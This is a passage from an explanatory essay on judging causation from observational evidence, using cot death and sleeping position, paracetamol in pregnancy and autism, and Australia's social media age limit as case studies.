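Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced the advice in 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain. Until the mid-1950s only one of them recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. From 1954 to 1988 a substantial proportion did. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Both reasons were causal claims too, and nobody had tested them.

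By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died with healthy babies. When Gilbert and colleagues combined them decades later, the odds of cot death were 2.93 times as high for babies on their fronts as for those on their backs (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Nobody combined them at the time. One of the researchers, Froggatt, doubted his own result because it was statistically significant for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the position in which parents found them. Another researcher, Bergman, reported that 85 per cent of the victims in a large American study were on their fronts, but claimed, without giving figures, that other babies in the community slept the same way.

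Bergman's rival explanation was specific and easy to check. An American study tested it in 1978 and 1979 and found that 81 per cent of the babies who died had usually slept on their fronts, compared with 72 per cent of the others. So he was partly right, but a difference remained. The study did not appear until 1992, and nobody published anything on sleeping position and cot death between 1970 and 1986.

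Gilbert and colleagues found 40 observational studies of sleeping position and sudden infant death, and no randomised trials. A trial would have been unethical by 1990, but perhaps not in 1970, when books disagreed about the best sleeping position. If front sleeping raises the risk of sudden infant death from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, a trial would need about 8,000 babies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, which would have been large for the time but possible.

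### The Avon study

Fleming (2018), in *The accidental epidemiologist*, recalls adding sleeping position to a study of cot deaths in Avon, England, because he expected to rule it out quickly. His laboratory had found that premature babies had more oxygen in their blood when they lay on their fronts. But 93 per cent of the 67 babies who died had been on their fronts, compared with 58 per cent of 131 healthy babies from the same neighbourhoods. Fleming, Gilbert and colleagues (1990), in *Interaction between bedding and sleeping position in the sudden infant death syndrome*, put the relative risk for babies sleeping on their fronts at 8.8.

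The paper's confidence interval of 7.0 to 11.0 looks much too narrow, because only about five of the babies who died had not been on their fronts. A simple calculation from the percentages gives an interval of roughly 3.4 to 24. Even at 3.4, the E-value is 6.3, so only a very strong hidden common cause could explain the result.

Critics of such studies objected that grieving parents might misremember how their baby had slept, and that the studies might not have allowed for other differences between families. A team in Tasmania dealt with the first objection by recording how babies slept at one month old, before anyone knew which of them would die. *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (1991) followed 3,110 babies at high risk, of whom 23 died of cot death. The researchers knew the sleeping position of only 15 of those 23. After allowing for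 birth weight and the mother's age, the odds of dying were 4.47 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.30 to 15.43, but faulty memories could not have produced the result.

The history of the advice answers the second objection better. Families whose babies are at low risk are more likely to follow health advice, whatever it is. While many experts recommended front sleeping, this tendency should have made it look safer than it was, so it can't explain why front sleeping looked dangerous. Once experts began to warn against front sleeping, the same tendency would have exaggerated the danger. Gilbert and colleagues found this pattern, with a combined odds ratio of 2.95 in studies before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. The true figure is probably between the two.

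### Deciding, and what followed

Suppose a doctor in 1970 feared that back sleeping would make one baby in 10,000 choke to death. If front sleeping raises the risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, putting babies on their backs would prevent 20 deaths in every 10,000. The doctor should then advise back sleeping if the probability that front sleeping causes the extra deaths is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. Two studies with similar results should have put the probability above that threshold.

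The feared harms turned out to be small. According to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), a study of 111 babies found that those on their backs still brought up milk but had no serious trouble breathing. The study was too small to detect a danger of 1 in 10,000, but a national rise in choking deaths would have been hard to miss while total deaths were falling. Back sleeping doubles the risk of a flattened head, but this is usually harmless, and only about 3 per cent of two-year-olds still have it. In a British study of over 14,000 infants, back sleepers had slightly lower development scores at six months but had caught up by eighteen months.

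Fleming's team could find no fault in its data, and in the summer of 1989 it began telling local midwives, doctors and health visitors about the results. The journal's reviewers were sceptical, and the paper took more than a year to appear. By then cot deaths in Avon had fallen by more than half, which helped the researchers answer letters to The Times accusing them of irresponsibility. The national Back to Sleep campaign began in December 1991, after the television presenter Anne Diamond, whose son had died that July, pressed the government to act.

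Fleming remembers that by late 1989 his team could not find any babies in Avon who routinely slept on their fronts. The team's second study is more useful than this recollection because it includes a numerical prediction. Wigfield, Fleming and colleagues (1992), in *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained*, found that front sleeping among healthy babies had dropped from 58 to 28 per cent. If babies who sleep on their fronts are 8.8 times as likely to die as those who don't, the average risk was at first 0.58 × 8.8 + 0.42, or 5.5 times the risk for babies not on their fronts. It should then have dropped to 0.28 × 8.8 + 0.72, or 3.2 times that risk. Avon had 3.5 cot deaths per 1,000 births before the change, so the rate afterwards should have been 3.5 × 3.2/5.5, or about 2.0, and it was actually 1.7.

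The same method works for the United States. Willinger and Hoffman (1998) report that front sleeping fell by 66 per cent between 1992 and 1996 while cot deaths fell by about 38 per cent, and they add that this can't prove causation. If 70 per cent of American babies slept on their fronts in 1992, close to the figure from the late 1970s, and front sleeping trebles the risk, the predicted fall in deaths is also 38 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the trebling is so uncertain, but a rival explanation would have to account for the size of both falls.

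There are several rival explanations. *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012* (Müller-Nordhorn, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) mentions that fewer parents were smoking, and that vaccination against whooping cough, which some studies link to fewer cot deaths, was rising again after a scare. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* adds a rise in breastfeeding. These trends probably helped, but they were gradual, and it would be odd if they had halved deaths in one English county just after its midwives changed their advice.

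Changes in diagnosis are a more serious rival explanation. Pelligra (2005) points out that American cot deaths had fallen from 1.3 to 1.03 per 1,000 births by the time the US campaign began in 1994, and that officials had adopted a stricter definition of cot death in 1991. But paediatricians had advised against putting babies to sleep on their fronts since 1992, so some of that fall may still be due to sleeping position. Relabelling matters more in later years. *Changes in the classification of sudden unexpected infant deaths* attributes 90 per cent of the fall in American cot deaths between 1999 and 2001 to a rise in deaths that doctors recorded as suffocation or as having an unknown cause. However, relabelling can't explain why deaths from all causes between one month and one year of age fell by 27 per cent from 1992 to 2001, because it doesn't change the total number of deaths.

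### What waiting cost

Even after the campaigns, some doctors resisted the advice. In a survey by Bonnie Hudak, American doctors with reservations most often cited a lack of published American data and their own past experience, according to the University at Buffalo's *Physicians Fail to Heed Academy Advice On How to Place Infants* (1995). Many also feared that babies would regurgitate milk. A critic who wants American data should explain why American babies would differ from those in Britain, Tasmania and New Zealand.

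To estimate how many deaths were due to the delay, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that from 1974 England and Wales could have had the death rate they reached in the year after the campaign, 0.6 per 1,000 births for babies over a month old. On that assumption there were 11,000 excess deaths by 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They put the total for the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more.

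That estimate is crude, as they acknowledge. It counts the whole difference as an effect of sleeping advice, including whatever smoking and vaccination contributed. It also assumes that someone would have acted on two studies whose combined confidence interval nearly included no effect. When Gilbert and colleagues compared the front with all other positions together, the evidence became statistically significant only in 1986. Counting 12 deaths a week from then gives about 3,700 excess deaths in England and Wales. If only half of those were due to the advice, well over a thousand babies still died because of the delay.

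In 1970 "correlation does not imply causation" would have been a good argument for a bigger study or a trial, but not for continuing to recommend that babies sleep on their fronts, because that advice had even less evidence behind it. By 1990 the critics' objections were specific and worth testing, and the Tasmanian team could test them while parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

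Nobody is yet sure how front sleeping kills. Fleming's group had planned to monitor babies sleeping in each position, but too few parents in Avon were still putting their babies to sleep on their fronts, and the experiment became unethical once the benefit of the advice was clear.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol, known in the US as acetaminophen or Tylenol, is the usual medicine for pain and fever in pregnancy, and more than half of pregnant women take it. In 2021 a group of scientists and doctors urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review its advice. According to *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD*, they had found links with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and similar conditions in 26 of 29 observational studies, which covered 220,000 mothers and children. *A Systematic Review of the Link Between Autism Spectrum Disorder and Acetaminophen*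 (2022) likewise found that all 13 studies it reviewed pointed the same way.

As with Hill's ulcer patients, agreement between studies means little if they share a flaw. The American society for specialists in high-risk pregnancy complained that these studies relied on women's own reports and did not measure doses precisely. One research team avoided both problems by measuring the drug in blood from the umbilical cord, and found that children with higher levels had two to three times the odds of ADHD. But paracetamol leaves the blood within hours, so the test shows only what a woman took around the birth, and not why she took it.

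Women take paracetamol because they are unwell, and *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* (2026) lists infection, psychiatric illness, smoking and body weight as factors that many studies did not measure. A 2026 meta-analysis by Juliana Oliveira and colleagues, *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, cites a study in which women with more of the genetic variants linked to ADHD were more likely to take the drug late in pregnancy. The odds of taking it were 11 per cent higher for each standard deviation of genetic risk. Women also pass these variants to their children, so the variants could produce a correlation even if the drug is harmless.

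If inherited or family factors fully explain the correlation, it should disappear between siblings whose mother took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not the other. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this in 2024 using the records of 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019, including about 186,000 whose mothers took the drug while pregnant. *Paracetamol in pregnancy: Navigating clinical uncertainty* (2026) summarises the results. Among all the children, doctors diagnosed autism in 1.42 per cent of those exposed and 1.33 per cent of the others. Between siblings, the hazard ratio for autism was 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.05 (the original paper's abstract gives 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04). The sibling comparison showed no clear link with ADHD or intellectual disability either.

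Fisher's genetic explanation for lung cancer failed this kind of test, because twins who smoked still got far more lung cancer than their non-smoking twins. The genetic explanation for the paracetamol correlation passed, but that correlation was also much weaker, with a relative risk of 1.07 (1.42/1.33) and an E-value of only 1.34.

### How much the siblings can show

The sibling comparison has a weakness, however. Only about 7.5 per cent of the Swedish mothers had a record of taking paracetamol, far fewer than the half or more that other sources report. Either Swedish women take it unusually rarely or the records miss most of its use. Missing records distort a comparison of siblings more than an ordinary comparison.

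Suppose 1,000 mothers have two children each. Of these, 400 take paracetamol in both pregnancies, 200 in one and 400 in neither, and use in each pregnancy has a one in five chance of being recorded. The records will show one sibling exposed and the other not in 168 families, but in 128 of those the mother took the drug in both pregnancies. If paracetamol raised the risk of autism by 20 per cent, an ordinary comparison would find an increase of about 10 per cent and the sibling comparison only about 4 per cent, which the Swedish interval does not exclude.

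This example assumes that the records miss women at random. If they mostly miss women who took a tablet or two, the study is still good evidence about heavier use, where a real effect would be most likely. Another criticism is that siblings' pregnancies can differ, since the mother may have had a fever during one and not the other. But if fever raised the risk of autism, that would make paracetamol look harmful, so fever can't easily explain why the correlation disappeared.

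### The announcement of September 2025

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol unless they had a very high fever they could not endure. The FDA began changing the drug's label the same day, although it acknowledged in a letter to doctors that nobody had established a causal link and that some studies contradicted one. British and European regulators replied that their advice had not changed and pregnant women could still take paracetamol when they needed it.

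If the whole Swedish difference is causal, avoiding paracetamol would prevent 9 cases of autism in every 10,000 pregnancies. But a woman with a fever also has to consider the harm the fever might do. Researchers have linked high temperatures early in pregnancy to miscarriage and to defects such as spina bifida. She also has few other drugs to take, since doctors advise against ibuprofen in later pregnancy. If an untreated fever does harm of similar seriousness in 1 pregnancy in 1,000, leaving it untreated is worse even if paracetamol certainly causes autism. If the figure is 1 in 10,000, avoiding the drug is better only when the probability that the difference is causal is above 1/9, or 11 per cent.

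The evidence about fever is also mostly observational, so anyone who dismisses the autism studies as mere correlation should be equally wary of the fever studies. But that uncertainty doesn't support the warning. An official who tells women to endure a fever relies on a weak correlation with autism and ignores a correlation with birth defects that may be stronger. The exception for very high fevers helps, but a woman with a moderate fever still has to guess whether to treat it.

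For a headache that will soon pass, going without the drug means an hour or two of pain. A woman who gives the link a 10 per cent chance of being causal would avoid a risk of about 1 in 11,000 by doing so, and she might reasonably decide either way. Doctors already advised taking the smallest dose that works for the shortest time, which suits both cases.

Later evidence has not strengthened the case for a warning. The meta-analysis by Oliveira's group estimated an 18 per cent increase in the odds of autism, but in September 2026 the journal printed two letters questioning it. Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) argue that the increase comes from one number that Oliveira's group copied wrongly from a study. Teichmann, Guida and Wender (2026) question the figure used for the Swedish study. A combined estimate of a small effect can depend heavily on a single large study, so that study is worth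 checking before relying on the estimate.

By 2025, objectors had named the hidden common causes and researchers had tested for them in more than two million children. The results should have changed the decision, because they lower the probability of a link enough that a general warning would probably do more harm than good, though they don't prove that heavy use is safe.

### Social media and teenagers

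Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Much of the public argument for such limits comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* shows rates of teenage anxiety and depression rising in the 2010s as smartphones and social media spread.

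*The Kids Are All Right Online* (The Thinkable Review and Ferguson, 2026) replies that correlation doesn't equal causation, but it also makes two specific objections. It says that such graphs often cover only a few convenient years, and that rates of mental illness can rise and fall for reasons nobody identifies. Anyone can check the first objection by extending the graph. The second is harder to answer, because the rise in the 2010s happened only once. Two rising lines are weak evidence of a link, as with sea levels and bread prices.

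Comparing teenagers with each other avoids this problem but raises others. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Even such a small percentage can correspond to a substantial difference in risk. If half of all teenagers are heavy users and 20 per cent of all teenagers are depressed, a correlation of that size would mean that 22.5 per cent of heavy users are depressed, compared with 17.5 per cent of the others. That relative risk of 1.3 would matter a great deal if it were causal, but an ordinary hidden common cause could easily produce it.

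Reviewing Haidt's book in Nature in 2024, the psychologist Candice Odgers offered reverse causation as a rival explanation. She argued that studies following the same teenagers over time tend to suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. She also thought that blaming social media could distract people from other causes of distress.

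*Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Lachlan Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research that links starting social media later with better mental health. But parents who make a child wait may also be stricter about bedtimes or have more time to spend with the child, so the research can't easily separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the parenting.

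### Why trials on individuals may miss the effect

Researchers have run experiments here, asking randomly chosen people to give up social media for a few weeks. Haidt responds to weak results from such trials by arguing that they test the wrong thing. A girl who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, but if they all gave it up they might see each other instead.

Suppose that pupils in a year group sleep better if they leave social media, which raises each pupil's well-being by 2 points on some scale. A pupil who is the only one to leave also misses out on what friends are doing, which lowers it by 2 points. A trial that assigns individual pupils to leave would find no effect. If everyone left, nobody would miss out, and more time together might add another 3 points. Each pupil would then gain 5 points, which the trial would not have measured.

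The trials can also overstate the benefit of giving up social media. Volunteers know whether they have given it up, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. A few weeks' break may also be more pleasant than a permanent ban, especially for isolated teenagers whose only friends are online.

So a trial on individuals can't settle what a ban would do, but the argument about groups doesn't justify dismissing every result that counts against Haidt's claim. If the argument is right, effects should be larger when whole schools or towns change together, which researchers can test. In a similar study in 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's arrival at different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Since a whole college usually gained access at once, this natural experiment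 captures effects on the group. However, the students were adults using an early version of one site.

### The first results from Australia

In January 2026 the Australian regulator, eSafety, announced that companies had removed access to millions of accounts (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, 2026). The results from surveys of children were less impressive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the limit and again about three months after it began.

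| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their well-being or in what they did offline, although the prime minister had hoped to see more children playing outside with their friends, as Internet Retailing reported. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a separate study of 408 teenagers, which found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly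 among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. The older teenagers make a rough comparison group, so the age limit may have had a little more effect than the fall alone suggests.

Critics can fairly say that the limit has not yet kept many children off social media, but this doesn't show that social media is harmless. Suppose that stopping use cuts a child's risk of depression from 20 per cent to 15, which would be a large effect. A fall of 4.4 percentage points in the share of children using the platforms would then reduce the share with depression by 0.22 points. That is fewer than two of the 803 children surveyed, too small a change for a study of that size to detect. The regulator thinks it is too early to judge the outcomes.

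The change in what children believe about each other may matter more. If Haidt is right that teenagers stay on social media because everyone else does, beliefs about what is normal should shift before behaviour does. The fall from 85 to 74 per cent fits that, though children might have changed their answers only because they had heard about the law.

### Whether to set an age limit

An age limit has drawbacks even if social media is harmful. Some children lose contact with friends or a source of support, and everyone may have to prove their age. Suppose these drawbacks amount to 1 unit of harm, and a limit would bring 20 units of benefit if social media is harmful and every child stopped using it. The limit is then justified if the probability that social media is harmful is above 5 per cent. But only about one in twenty Australian children who had been using restricted platforms had stopped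 after three months. If the benefit shrinks in proportion while the drawbacks stay the same, the benefit is only 1 unit, which would just equal the drawbacks even if social media were certain to be harmful. The benefit would be smaller still if it depends on whole groups of friends leaving together.

How well a limit works in practice can therefore matter as much to a government as whether the correlation is causal. For a parent, though, even a modest probability of harm would justify delaying a child's first account, because the delay has little downside, the parent can reverse it, and several families can agree to do it together.

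Odgers made the objection specific, and nobody has fully answered it. It was a good reason to introduce the age limit in stages, but not a sufficient reason to reject the limit, since the possible harm is large and no trial on individuals could have ruled it out. If some regions had started a year before others, in random order, researchers could have compared them. Because the whole country started on the same day, they have to compare Australian children's answers with the same children's earlier ones, while the children get older and other things in their lives change too.

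Other countries could still produce better evidence. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are moving towards similar laws, according to Xinhua, and if they begin at different times, each can serve as a comparison for the others. Australia's regulator will question the families in its study again at the end of 2026 and 2027. If platforms enforce the limit properly by then, researchers could also compare children just under 16 with those just over it, as the Welsh vaccine study did with people born just before and after a cutoff date. But those children's access would differ by only a few months, so the comparison would miss any harm that takes years to develop.
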